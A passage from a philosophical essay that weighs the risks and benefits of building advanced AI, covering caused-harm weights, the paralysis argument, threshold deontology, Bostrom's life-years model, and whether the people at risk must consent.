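When this version is applied to AI, the largest acceptable risk depends heavily on how we count violations. If killing all of humanity is a single violation, an 8% risk is below the 10% maximum. If it is eight billion violations, the largest acceptable risk is about one in 80 billion. The second count is surely closer to what most believers in the rule mean, and no AI developer could plausibly claim to meet that limit.

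Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum doubt that any method of this kind can capture what is wrong with taking risks. Suppose a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone. A deontologist may want to say that he still wronged the people he passed. But the standard method gives a harmless outcome the same value whether the danger was large or negligible. Lazar responds by adjusting the values themselves. He thinks that when a soldier kills an innocent person, the killing is worse the more likely it was that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk shows less respect. If we extended this to risks that never materialize, people could have a complaint against AI developers even in the ninety-two worlds where AI does no harm.

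### The Faust parameter

People who discuss AI often propose limits on acceptable risk, usually without a theory behind them. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, defines his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%. Many readers mistook this limit on the risk he would accept for a forecast of the risk itself. He separately put the chance that the race to build AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%.

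Häggström reads the parameter more broadly, as the chance of extinction below which a person would not want to halt AI development. He doesn't give a figure for his own threshold, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He doubts that expected deaths alone can settle the matter when probabilities are tiny, although he says they deserve very serious weight. He also thinks developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model, rather than critics having to show it is large.

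His most useful warning is against applying the parameter to each release separately. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for each new model from every other company. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases it is about 49%, so humanity is more likely than not to be extinct, even though every release met the standard. Keeping the total risk at 2% over 35 releases would mean limiting each one to about 0.06%.

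The risks may not be independent. If what makes one model safe also makes similar models safe, surviving the first few releases is good evidence that the next few will be safe, and the total risk could stay much closer to 2%. But each model is usually more capable than the last, so evidence from earlier models may not apply to later ones. Either way, a limit on risk makes sense only for a whole program of development. Lazar ends *Duty and Doubt* by calling for a theory of how to act well over a series of choices, and *Anton's Game* (2016), his paper on repeated decisions, explores where simple expected-value reasoning falls short. Without such a theory, a developer's promise to keep each release below some level of risk provides very little assurance.

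### The paralysis argument

Lazar's method can also be used to argue against giving any extra weight to causing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen, who follow the version in Lazar's *In dubious battle*, argue that anyone who gives causing harm this extra weight must conclude that we should do as little as possible with our lives. They offer this conclusion, which they don't believe, as a reason to think that something is wrong with the usual deontological principles.

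A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes an egg, and so which person is born. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay many other people, and some of them may conceive a child that day. Your trip can therefore lead to the birth of someone who would otherwise never have existed. That person will delay other people in turn, and within a few generations the population will be quite different from what it would have been if you had stayed at home.

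The new people will have accidents and commit crimes, but they will also save strangers' lives. Over the centuries, your trip to buy milk may lead to thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others. You have no reason to expect it to cause more deaths than it prevents, or fewer.

The next step in the argument is to classify these effects as harms you do or harms you allow. If you drive, a chain of events runs from your driving to each death, so you seem to have done harm. If you stay at home, other people will die who would have lived had you gone out, but you seem merely to allow their deaths. Since causing harm weighs more than allowing it, the deaths your driving would cause give you a reason to stay at home. The lives your trip would save don't cancel this reason, because of the harm-benefit asymmetry. The milk doesn't cancel it either, and even saving a child from drowning wouldn't,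 since the unforeseeable effects of any act reach far more people than the foreseeable ones. The same is true of almost everything else you could do, so you should try to do nothing.

MacAskill and Mogensen support this reasoning with a thought experiment. A sealed box contains two dice, the Dice of Fortuna, with an unknown number of sides. If you shake the box, you win a dollar. If the dice come up below their average total, someone's life will be saved. Otherwise, someone will die. The odds are roughly even, so a consequentialist who looks only at the number of deaths has little reason to care whether you shake the box. Almost all deontologists would say you must not shake it. If killing someone counts 20 against an action and saving someone counts 1 in its favor, shaking the box is worth about half of 1 minus half of 20, or −9.5, and a dollar won't make up the difference. MacAskill and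 Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is like shaking the box over and over.

### Ways to escape paralysis

The natural response, roughly the view of the philosopher James Lenman, is that effects nobody could foresee don't count. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this depends on what "foresee" means. If it means knowing that something will happen, we could ignore the risks of drunk driving. If it means that the effect is likely enough, we need a probability cutoff, and the button that might kill a million people is a problem for any fixed cutoff.

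Another response is that the deaths are other people's doing. In reply, they ask us to imagine an arms dealer who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator and knows that a competitor will make the sale if he doesn't. He should refuse, and the obvious reason is that selling would involve him in the murders even though someone else commits them.

On Woollard's account, doing harm requires an unbroken chain of substantial facts, and a chain that runs through centuries of traffic probably has a gap. MacAskill and Mogensen reply by imagining a magician's box that contains millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press a button on the box, the person in the middle of the front row of the audience will die. You would clearly kill her by pressing it, even though you have no idea whether every link in the chain meets Woollard's requirements.

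MacAskill and Mogensen argue that an act can harm people even if it can't harm those who wouldn't have existed without it. They accept that our acts will eventually determine everyone who exists, but they expect this to take hundreds or thousands of years. Until then, people who exist because of our acts will injure many others who would have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen also reject the defense that your trip leaves nobody worse off in expectation.

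They are less confident that sitting still counts as allowing harm, because people can sometimes kill by keeping still, as in Bennett's example of a man who stays on someone's chest. They think such cases are unusual. If complete stillness doesn't minimize the harm you do, they think whatever does would be nearly as bad, such as giving up all plans and drifting from impulse to impulse.

MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is for deontologists to escape paralysis by devoting their lives to the long-term future. A premise of the paralysis argument is that the good you are trying to do is small compared with the unforeseeable effects of your act. This is true of buying milk and even of saving a child, but it may not be true of reducing the risk of human extinction, because that benefit is itself an effect on the entire future. Devoting your life to the long-term future is extremely demanding,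 but MacAskill and Mogensen note that consequentialism is equally demanding, so deontologists would lose one of their favorite objections to it.

This escape may not succeed, because preventing a pandemic also changes who is born, and so leads to countless unforeseeable deaths. If those deaths count 20 times as much as the lives saved by accident, the intended benefit must be enormous to outweigh them. An AI developer who hopes to prevent pandemics and wars could claim the same permission, but the same weighting would also give extra weight to the harm from any catastrophe the AI caused.

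The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses a simpler solution, credited to David O'Brien. It relies on the doctrine of double effect, the view that intending harm, or using it as a means, is harder to justify than causing it as a side effect. If constraints apply only to harm that we intend or use as a means, a trip to the supermarket doesn't violate them. But driving over the man on the path to reach the five doesn't either, since his death does nothing to help the rescue. Most deontologists would find that unacceptable. Deontologists who accepted this solution would also lose their objection to AI, because no developer intends a catastrophe or needs one as a means. They could only compare expected harms and benefits, and in the invented example that comparison favors building.

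The post suggests that we may react to harms that are easy to picture and care less about unknown victims in the distant future. If that is the only difference between the man on the path and the victims of our shopping trips, it is a poor reason to protect him and not them.

### Whether foreseeable AI risk is different

Taken literally, the paralysis argument implies that building AI is wrong, along with nearly everything else people do. It helps AI developers only if we respond by no longer giving extra weight to the harm people cause. Anyone who wants to keep that extra weight and still use it to argue against building AI has to find a relevant difference between the risk from AI and the deaths that follow from buying milk.

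The most promising difference is in the evidence. If you drive to the supermarket, some people will die on the roads decades from now because you did, but you have no reason to think that more people will die than if you had stayed at home. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this "simple cluelessness", as opposed to "complex cluelessness", where there is evidence on both sides and we don't know how to weigh it. The risk from AI isn't a case of simple cluelessness, because developers and outside experts can describe how an advanced system might kill people, and many give the danger a substantial probability.

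A deontologist could therefore say that causing harm gets extra weight only when the agent has evidence that her act makes harm of that kind more likely. This rule would not apply to shoppers. It would still apply to the Dice of Fortuna, because nobody dies from the dice if the box stays shut. It also avoids the problem with Lenman's view, because it compares the probability of harm under two options and does not depend on whether a probability is above some cutoff.

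A drawback of the rule is that it seems to excuse the arms dealer, since his refusal wouldn't make the murders any less likely. It might also excuse an AI company whose rival was about to release an equally dangerous system. The rule also depends on how we sort harms into kinds. Building AI makes death from AI more likely, but in the invented example it makes death from all causes combined less likely. A deontologist would have to consider the AI deaths separately, as she already must under the harm-benefit asymmetry.

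Even so, the rule seems more reasonable than paralysis or giving up constraints altogether, because people can act on it. A shopper can't take care to avoid deaths she can't connect with any particular route or time of day, but a developer can test a model for longer, restrict what it can do, delay its release or decide not to build it.

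## How each view changes the calculation

People who give extra weight to causing harm rarely say how much. A large enough weight can reverse the case for building AI, and how large it must be depends on which benefits of AI we count.

### Weighing catastrophes against catastrophes

Let *b* be the risk of an existential catastrophe this century without advanced AI, *a* the risk that AI causes one, and *r* the risk from other causes that remains with AI. A consequentialist who counts only catastrophes should accept AI if *a* + *r* is below *b*. In the running example, *b* is 12%, *a* is 8% and *r* is 2%, so she accepts AI because the total risk is 10% with it and 12% without it.

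Let k be the caused-harm weight, which is how many times more a harm counts if you cause it than if you fail to prevent it. The test becomes ka + r < b, or k < (b − r)/a, so the risk AI removes must be more than k times the risk it adds. In the example, AI removes ten percentage points of risk and adds eight, so k must be below 1.25.

That limit is very low. Someone with a weight of 1.3 would have to reject building AI, although the same weight would let her run over one person to save two, which most believers in constraints would forbid. Making AI better at preventing other disasters barely helps, since removing all 12 points would raise the limit only to 1.5. Making AI safer helps much more, because if AI still removes ten points but adds fewer than two, building it is permissible even with a weight of 5.

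Most of the other danger would also come from people, such as those who start wars or release engineered viruses. If every catastrophe that somebody causes counted k times, the weight would apply to both sides and cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* discusses this problem as the paradox of deontology, which is that if killing is so bad, it is odd to forbid a killing that would prevent more killings. Some deontologists reply that wrongs to different people don't add up, because nobody suffers the total. But then harms to different people don't seem to add up either, and eight billion deaths would be no worse than one. The weighted test avoids this by adding up all harms and giving extra weight only to the ones the agent causes, though Kagan would still ask for a reason for that extra weight.

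The formula also goes wrong when disaster is nearly certain. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless we build an AI system to deflect it, and the system has an 8% chance of killing everyone. The limit on k is 100/8, or 12.5, so under the formula someone who sets k at 20 must let the asteroid hit. That seems absurd, because the asteroid would have killed anyone the AI might kill.

Kamm's point that killing usually takes away life the victim would otherwise have had suggests a correction. If the dangers are independent, humanity would otherwise have survived in a fraction 1 − b of the worlds where AI causes a catastrophe. If we give extra weight only to those catastrophes, the test becomes ka(1 − b) + ab + r < b. With the asteroid, b is 1, so k drops out and we may build. In the running example, the limit on k rises only from 1.25 to about 1.28, so the simpler formula is good enough.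 A strict deontologist may refuse the correction, because Franz murdered his prisoner even though Hans would otherwise have done so. But she then has to accept the simpler formula's verdict about the asteroid.

The result also depends on which dangers belong in b. An objector might count only what ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, calls exogenous threats, such as an asteroid impact, on the grounds that people could simply stop threatening each other. With the earlier bound of about 0.1% a century for natural extinction, the limit on k falls to roughly 0.01, and even a consequentialist, whose k is 1, would reject an AI risk above 0.1%.

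But a consequentialist has no reason to ignore wars, since deaths from war count as much as deaths from asteroids. She should leave out only the danger that people would remove by other means if they didn't build AI. If treaties and better vaccines would lower the risk without AI (b) from 12% to 9%, AI with a total risk of 10% fails her test even if she gives no extra weight to causing harm.

### Weighing years of life against years of life

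Causing harm has to count for far more to change the result if we measure the benefits of AI in years of life. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if a launch succeeds, so launching raises life expectancy at any risk of universal death below about 97%. Replying to a reader, Bostrom warned that it would be misleading to call such a risk "acceptable" on this basis, because the model leaves out much that matters. The model gives no extra weight to causing harm, so we add that weight in our own extension below.

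Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. If it does, each person loses the 40 years they would otherwise have had. If it succeeds, each person gains 1,360 years. The expected gain is therefore 1,360(1 − x) years and the expected loss is 40x years. Since the developers cause the loss, we multiply it by k, and launching passes if

1,360(1 − x) > 40kx.

Dividing both sides by 40 gives 34(1 − x) > kx, so x must be below 34/(34 + k). With k = 1, this is 34/35, or about 97%, Bostrom's figure. The table also applies this reasoning to two less generous assumptions from his paper. In one, people value each future year 3% less than the year before, which makes the 40 years worth about 18 and the 1,400 years worth about 33. In the other, a successful launch gives people 60 years.

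| Caused-harm weight (k) | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 7% | 5% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

If the AI risk is 8%, as in the running example, launching passes on the 1,400-year assumption unless k is above about 390. With discounting the limit is about 9, and with a life expectancy of 60 years it is about 6. So a defender of AI who relies on Bostrom's figures can concede that causing a death is a hundred times as bad as failing to prevent one, but only if she also holds that people should value a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year.

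Someone might also value those distant years less for reasons other than discounting. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Someone who would refuse values the first extra decades more than later ones, and so should tolerate less risk even if she sees no difference between doing and allowing. A better life after the launch would raise the tolerable risk. If life became ten times as good, Bostrom's limit for the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 93%. With k = 10, it would be 58%.

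We can put the same weight into the model in which Bostrom lets the launch date vary. People die at a rate m of one in 40 a year while they wait, and safety work reduces the AI risk at a steady rate s. The value of launching at time t is then proportional to e^(−mt)[34 − (34 + k)x(t)], where x(t) is the AI risk at that time. Setting its rate of change to zero shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

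34/(34 + k) × m/(m + s).

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, the best delay at k = 1 is eight months, which matches Bostrom's result. The best delay grows to about three years at k = 10, 13 years at k = 100 and 33 years at k = 1,000. A developer who accepts both the model and a strong rule against causing harm should therefore usually wait for a safer launch rather than give up on AI. At k = 1,000, many older people would die before the launch.

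### Why the two calculations differ

Both limits on k are the expected benefit divided by the expected harm that the developers cause. When we compare catastrophes, that ratio is 10 to 8. When we compare years of life, success adds 34 times as many years as failure takes away, and with an 8% risk of failure, success is 11.5 times as likely. Multiplying 34 by 11.5 gives the limit of about 390.

The two calculations differ because only the second counts ordinary deaths. The first leaves out a person who dies at 80 in a world without AI, because her death isn't an existential catastrophe. In the second, she has lost more than a thousand years that AI could have given her, and so has nearly everyone else. Similarly, in a model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but might end humanity. She tolerates a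 much greater cumulative risk if the AI also reduces mortality.

Bostrom says in a note that we can read the risk more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One of his readers pointed out that the simple model would then also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years. Most people would find that horrifying. A weight of only 1.1 on causing harm is enough to reject the deal, since it is justified only at weights below 34 × 3/97, or about 1.05.

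Bostrom replied that killing a random part of humanity might differ from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the outcomes matched. His reply relies on the distinction between doing and allowing, and it fits a government that leaves AI companies alone better than it fits the companies. If he gives weight to that distinction, it should count equally against a company that launches.

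### Adding future generations

The same reader noticed that the massacre would be better than the gamble in one respect, because the surviving 3% could rebuild and have descendants. The gamble, with its 97% chance of killing everyone, would probably leave nobody to do so. Bostrom's model leaves out this difference because it counts only people who already exist.

Even a small concern for future people makes the delay much longer. In another comment under Bostrom's paper, this reader reran the timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

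If future people count as much as we do, they dominate the calculation. Suppose that every existential catastrophe means extinction, and that without one humanity would last a million years with a steady population of eight billion, for a total of 8,000 trillion years of life. Lowering total risk from 12% to 10% then saves 160 trillion expected years. Extending the lives of everyone now alive by 1,360 years, the benefit on which most of Bostrom's case rests, adds only about 10 trillion. If AI raised total risk by an eighth of a percentage point, the expected loss of future life would cancel the whole benefit of longer lives.

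So a consequentialist who counts future people is largely back to comparing a + r with b. For someone who gives extra weight to causing harm, the effect of counting them depends on whether extinction harms people who will never be born. If it does, and k applies to all the years that an AI catastrophe would take away, the limit on k in the running example is about 1.27, almost the same as before. If it doesn't, k applies only to the deaths of the eight billion people now alive. The developers would cause these people an expected loss of about 26 billion years, against an expected gain of some 170 trillion years from a safer future and longer lives. The limit on k is then more than 6,000.

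This is awkward for opponents of AI who appeal both to future generations and to the wrongness of causing harm. If failing to create people doesn't harm them, counting future generations strengthens the case for building AI whenever it lowers total risk. Opponents could argue that ending humanity is a serious wrong even if it harms nobody unborn, but a rule against killing doesn't establish that. They may find it easier to deny that AI lowers total risk, and the expert forecasts described earlier give some support for this.

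She could also argue for waiting. Bostrom mentions a model by Binder in which waiting is best as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk. If that risk is 12% a century, the AI risk is 8%, and success would end the other dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by at least about 0.12 percentage points. When we counted only deaths among people now alive, this threshold was 0.8 points. If natural hazards were the only background risk, at one in 87,000 a year, the threshold would be about 0.001 points, and waiting a very long time could be worthwhile.

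People disagree about whether to count future people this way. One commenter under Bostrom's paper called it "ghastly" to let vast numbers of potential people reduce everyone alive to a rounding error, while others thought it monstrous to ignore those potential people. Bostrom defended his narrower approach as one component of a more complex view. That seems reasonable, but it means the 97% figure can't settle on its own whether to build AI.

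### Absolute, weighted and threshold constraints

A constraint can be expressed as a caused-harm weight, but it can also be absolute, so that no benefit overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects absolute constraints with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Applying an absolute constraint to risk requires some limit on the probability of harm, and such limits bring their own problems. Whatever the limit is, the background risk doesn't affect whether an action is permitted. If a developer may not impose an 8% risk of killing everyone, that holds whether humanity's chance of destruction without AI is 12% or 99%.

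Threshold deontology is a compromise in which a constraint holds until obeying it would have terrible enough consequences. Beyond that point, the consequences determine what is right. You might be forbidden to torture one innocent person to save two others, but permitted to do it to save a thousand. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, describe deontologists who think constraints may give way "if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe".

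Philosophers disagree about whether the threshold should be fixed or should slide with the seriousness of the wrong, so that a worse act must do more good to be permitted. Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose making such views precise with mathematical threshold functions. For AI, much depends on whether the function requires a minimum number of lives saved or a minimum ratio of lives saved to lives taken.

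In the running example, building AI causes 640 million expected deaths among eight billion people and prevents 800 million, for a net saving of 160 million. If the threshold is a net saving of a thousand lives, building AI saves 160,000 times as many as required. But if you must save a thousand lives for each one you take, AI would have to save 640 billion people, about 80 times the world's population.

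| View | Condition for building AI | Verdict in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism, counting catastrophes | a + r < b | Build |
| Absolute constraint | a is below a small limit, whatever b is | Don't build, unless the limit is above 8% |
| Weighted constraint | ka + r < b | Don't build if k is 1.25 or more |
| Fixed threshold | Enough lives at stake, and a + r < b | Build, if the threshold is a net saving of a thousand lives |
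| Sliding threshold | b − r is more than k times a | Same as the weighted constraint |

The last line of the table is the weighted test in another form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Amartya Sen with a similar result, that a sliding threshold may permit and forbid exactly the same acts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does. Some deontologists would regard that as a defeat, but I don't think it should trouble anyone mainly concerned with what developers may do, because the same acts would be permitted under both views.

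### Extinction on both sides

Threshold deontology allows breaking a rule when the consequences of following it are terrible enough, and extinction seems to be the clearest possible case. But the usual examples weigh a small wrong against a huge disaster, such as torturing one person to prevent a million deaths. With AI, the wrong is also a chance of extinction. A developer who cites a 12% risk of extinction to justify breaking the rule would be replacing it with a 10% risk, most of which the developer would cause.

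If the threshold depends only on what would happen if the developers held back, a 12% chance of extinction presumably passes it. Threshold deontologists disagree about how to reason beyond the threshold. If they compare only outcomes, they should favor building, since the chance of extinction is 10% if the developers build and 12% if they hold back. If they still give extra weight to harm that the agent causes, a weight of 5 produces the earlier totals of 42 for building and 12 for holding back, so they should favor holding back.

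A fixed threshold gives strange results at this scale. If the rule required only a net saving of a thousand lives, you could not kill one person to save 900, but you could kill 640 million people to save 641 million. The rule would protect one stranger much better than it protected those 640 million. A sliding threshold avoids this problem, so it seems better. In the running example, it forbids building.

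The answer would change if AI prevented far more danger than it caused. If humanity faced a 90% chance of catastrophe without AI, and building it still meant an 8% risk from AI and a 2% risk from everything else, AI would remove 11 times as much risk as it added. Someone who gives the risks they cause 10 times the weight of the risks they fail to prevent could then accept building it. McNaughton and Rawling's phrase "the only way" also matters, because the background danger can't justify building AI if a less dangerous measure would deal with that danger.

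Another way to defend building AI is to say that constraints become insignificant when the stakes are high enough. In *Staking our future*, Andreas Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle and argues that there are strong grounds to reject it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a more cautious version, which *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls "extremely modest". It requires people to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, but only if "there are no serious side-constraints". Someone who thinks that imposing an 8% risk of extinction breaks a serious constraint can accept this version and still oppose building AI.

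### The charge that the numbers are arbitrary

Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes a view on which consequentialist principles take over once a certain number of lives is at risk. He objects that nobody can explain why the number should be a thousand rather than 900 or 2,000. The same objection applies to the caused-harm weight, since there is no obvious reason to choose 10 over 12. Some critics see a more basic problem than choosing the number. They think that if killing is wrong in itself, and not because of its effects, there is no common scale on which to weigh it against lives saved.

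Alexander also notes that thresholds could reward people for making a situation worse. If you are one life short of the threshold, it might be permissible to pull another person into danger so that you may then kill one innocent person to save everybody else. Similarly, if an AI company's earlier models made bioweapons easier to design, they would have raised the background risk, and the company would find it easier to justify building a more dangerous system. A threshold deontologist could refuse to let the company count dangers it created, but other companies could still count them.

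Michael Moore (2018) replies to the general charge in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, arguing that thresholds need not be foreign to deontology. He holds that the strongest duty prevails on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save a few people, but a duty to save a great many can be stronger still. This explains why there might be a threshold, but not where it is.

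Deontologists could also treat the threshold as a range. Below it you must obey the rule, above it you must break it, and within it you may do either. This fits how people judge such cases, since most are confident that it is wrong to kill one person to save two and right to kill one to save a million, but are unsure about many numbers in between. The range would still have edges, but a vague boundary isn't a reason to deny a difference, just as there is a difference between being bald and not being bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

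Consequentialists also have to choose numbers that nobody can derive from first principles. In Bostrom's model, raising the discount rate from 0% to 3% lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, and philosophers don't agree on how to decide how much a distant year of life matters. So the arbitrariness of k is little reason to prefer a theory without it.

We often don't need an exact value. When we compare only catastrophes in the running example, a weight of 2 gives the same answer as a weight of 2,000, as does any threshold ratio above 1.25. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, the verdict changes at a weight of about 390. Suppose someone is sure that she may not kill one person to save five and sure that she may do it to save a thousand, but is unsure about the numbers in between. She should oppose building AI if she compares only catastrophes. In Bostrom's model, her weight could be above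 or below 390, so she would need to think harder about how much worse it is to kill than to let someone die before reaching a verdict.

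## Whether the people at risk must consent

Bostrom rejects comparisons between AI development and Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people without superintelligence will still die. He prefers to compare it to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent as well as a favorable balance of risk and benefit. If she operates on a competent adult who has refused, she wrongs him, even if she saves his life.

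Consent matters because it can remove the objection to causing harm. Quinn gives people a say over their own bodies, and that includes permission as well as refusal. Suppose everyone on Earth freely accepted the risk from AI. The developers would still cause any catastrophe that followed, but nobody could complain of being endangered against their will. It would then be hard to justify giving the harm extra weight, so the caused-harm weight k would fall to 1. In the running example, the developers would be permitted to build AI, because it lowers total risk.

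AI developers do not have permission from the people they put at risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the bridge begins to rise and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would say no, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

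### The patient's own preferences

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in a comment under Bostrom's paper. A patient's preferences normally decide whether surgery goes ahead, but Kulveit thought Bostrom's analysis ignored such preferences and left the decision to "a utilitarian social planner". He added that people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end.

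Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, but that someone can still analyze the trade-offs to inform it. He said we can likewise work out how different choices about AI would affect people's interests without saying who should choose. He also expected the outcome to depend on processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so he thought the main question might be how people could nudge those processes.

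This is a fair defense of the paper, since telling a patient the odds is different from operating on him. But it also means that the surgery comparison can't justify a launch. If building superintelligence is like surgery, a developer who has shown that the odds are good still has to ask the people at risk for their consent. Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient without asking, on the assumption that he would agree, but that exception doesn't cover developers, because they could ask.

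### Geoengineering as a precedent

The equivalent of the patient here is the world's eight billion people, who disagree with one another. Häggström thinks the closest example in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter climate change, for instance by spraying sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Like AI in Bostrom's argument, geoengineering is proposed as a remedy for an existing danger but brings new dangers, and nobody could opt out of its effects. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of geoengineering guidelines, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally obtain" their prior informed consent.

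Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* gives two reasons for wanting consent. Consent can make a decision legitimate, and it can justify exposing a particular person to a risk. A decision can be legitimate even if the risk it imposes on a particular person isn't justified, and vice versa. For example, an elected council may have had the right to approve an airport, but a family under the flight path still has a complaint about the noise.

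People can agree explicitly, one by one, or tacitly, through behavior that implies acceptance. Failing that, institutions that represent them can decide on their behalf. (Some philosophers also appeal to what people would agree to out of self-interest, but nobody has actually given that kind of consent.)

### One refusal among eight billion

Doctors rely on explicit individual consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this gives a single patient with no expertise a veto, even against many expert physicians. This works because the patient is mostly deciding about himself. If he refuses an operation, other patients can still have it. But a person who vetoed superintelligence would be refusing it for everyone else too.

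In *Informed Consent Out of Context*, Hansson (2006) argues that attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to fields such as engineering and land-use planning have failed. Häggström explains that if every person has a veto, almost no project that affects many people can go ahead, including the kinds that made societies rich. If they don't, Hansson thinks we shouldn't call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

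With AI, unanimous consent is impossible. Even if only one person in a million refused, 8,000 people would refuse, and any one of them would be enough to stop the project. Some would refuse on principle, others because they had misunderstood the question, and a few might hold out for money. Wong adds that consent is valid only if it is informed and voluntary. It's hard to inform people about a risk when experts disagree so widely about its size, and people's consent is hardly voluntary if they can't avoid the risk by refusing.

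In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 response to Bostrom, Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to "a blanket prohibition", which he thinks goes a bit too far. A strict deontologist who welcomed the prohibition would have to explain why one person's refusal shouldn't also stop a new airport, which might lead to a fatal crash. She could restrict the veto to serious risks, but then she would have to say how serious, and she would face the same problems as anyone else who sets a limit on risk.

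### Whether using AI counts as agreeing to it

Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a cover letter hasn't accepted a risk of extinction, though an AI company might say that people have accepted AI by using it. Similarly, someone who gets into a taxi accepts the risks of ordinary traffic but not of reckless driving. In a survey reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 46% of US adults said they used AI tools at least weekly, while 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe.

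Some writers on risk argue that people who tolerate one technology have tacitly consented to any other that is about as dangerous. Wong objects that this argument requires an objective scale for comparing very different risks. It also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and across different areas of life. And it would let experts decide what everyone else has agreed to, since only experts could apply the scale.

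Tacit consent also requires a way to refuse. A diner who orders a meal tacitly agrees to pay for it, because he could have left without ordering. A person who has never used a chatbot would be in as much danger from superintelligence as someone who uses one every day, so people cannot refuse the risk by avoiding chatbots.

### What a majority can authorize

Häggström concluded in 2025 that informed consent, as doctors understand it, doesn't suit engineering projects that affect all of society, but he insisted that AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thought this would require elections with campaigns centered on AI risk and voters who were well informed about it, and he saw neither at the time. In his 2026 response he asked for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population", and accused Bostrom of elitism for not mentioning consent in his paper.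 He also anticipated the reply that people would favor a quick launch if they understood what they really wanted. He called this paternalism, and found it unacceptable when pursuing longer lives might mean a 95% chance that everyone dies.

These two demands are quite different. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an American election couldn't provide the consent of a world majority, even if every voter were perfectly informed. Many people elsewhere live in countries without free elections. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves "democratically authorised", and whether democracies want anyone to build such powerful systems at all. It isn't obvious that the companies can answer either question.

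Researchers on geoengineering have similarly retreated from individual consent. Wong reports that David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer recommended informed consent for geoengineering research in 2009 but had abandoned the idea by 2013. They argued instead that a decision is legitimate if legitimate institutions make it, represent everyone it affects and respect those people's moral rights. Wong thinks whether this is enough depends on one's view of democracy. People who believe citizens should take part directly in decisions are unlikely to be satisfied with a vote by their representatives.

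A majority vote also can't do everything that individual consent does. If a man's body belongs to him in Quinn's sense, his neighbors can't give up his rights for him. Yet we let majorities decide on speed limits and power stations, even though some of the people who die as a result will have voted against them. Most plausibly, a vote can make a decision legitimate without fully answering the complaints of the people who were outvoted.

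If consent removes the extra weight on caused harm only for the people who give it, we can estimate how many people must consent. Let c be the share of humanity that consents. Harm to these people has weight 1 and harm to everyone else has weight k, so the average weight is c + (1 − c)k. In the running example, building is permissible if this average is below 1.25, so c must be more than (k − 1.25)/(k − 1). With k = 1.5, more than half of humanity would have to consent. The required share rises to about 94% with k = 5 and about 99% with k = 20.

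In Bostrom's undiscounted calculation of life-years, the limit on k is about 390, so even someone who sets k at 1,000 would need the consent of only 61%. Häggström's solid majority might therefore be enough for someone who accepts Bostrom's figures, but it would fall far short for someone who compares only catastrophes and sets k at 5.

The timing of the vote matters too. Stephen Gardiner, whom Wong cites, warns that research into geoengineering creates "institutional momentum" towards using it. A company that has spent billions of dollars training a system would also find it hard to accept a refusal, which is a reason to hold the vote before training rather than before release. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that the consent of the governed is an ongoing process, which citizens must be able to withdraw from. If nobody could switch a superintelligence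 off, people who had voted for it could not later withdraw their consent.

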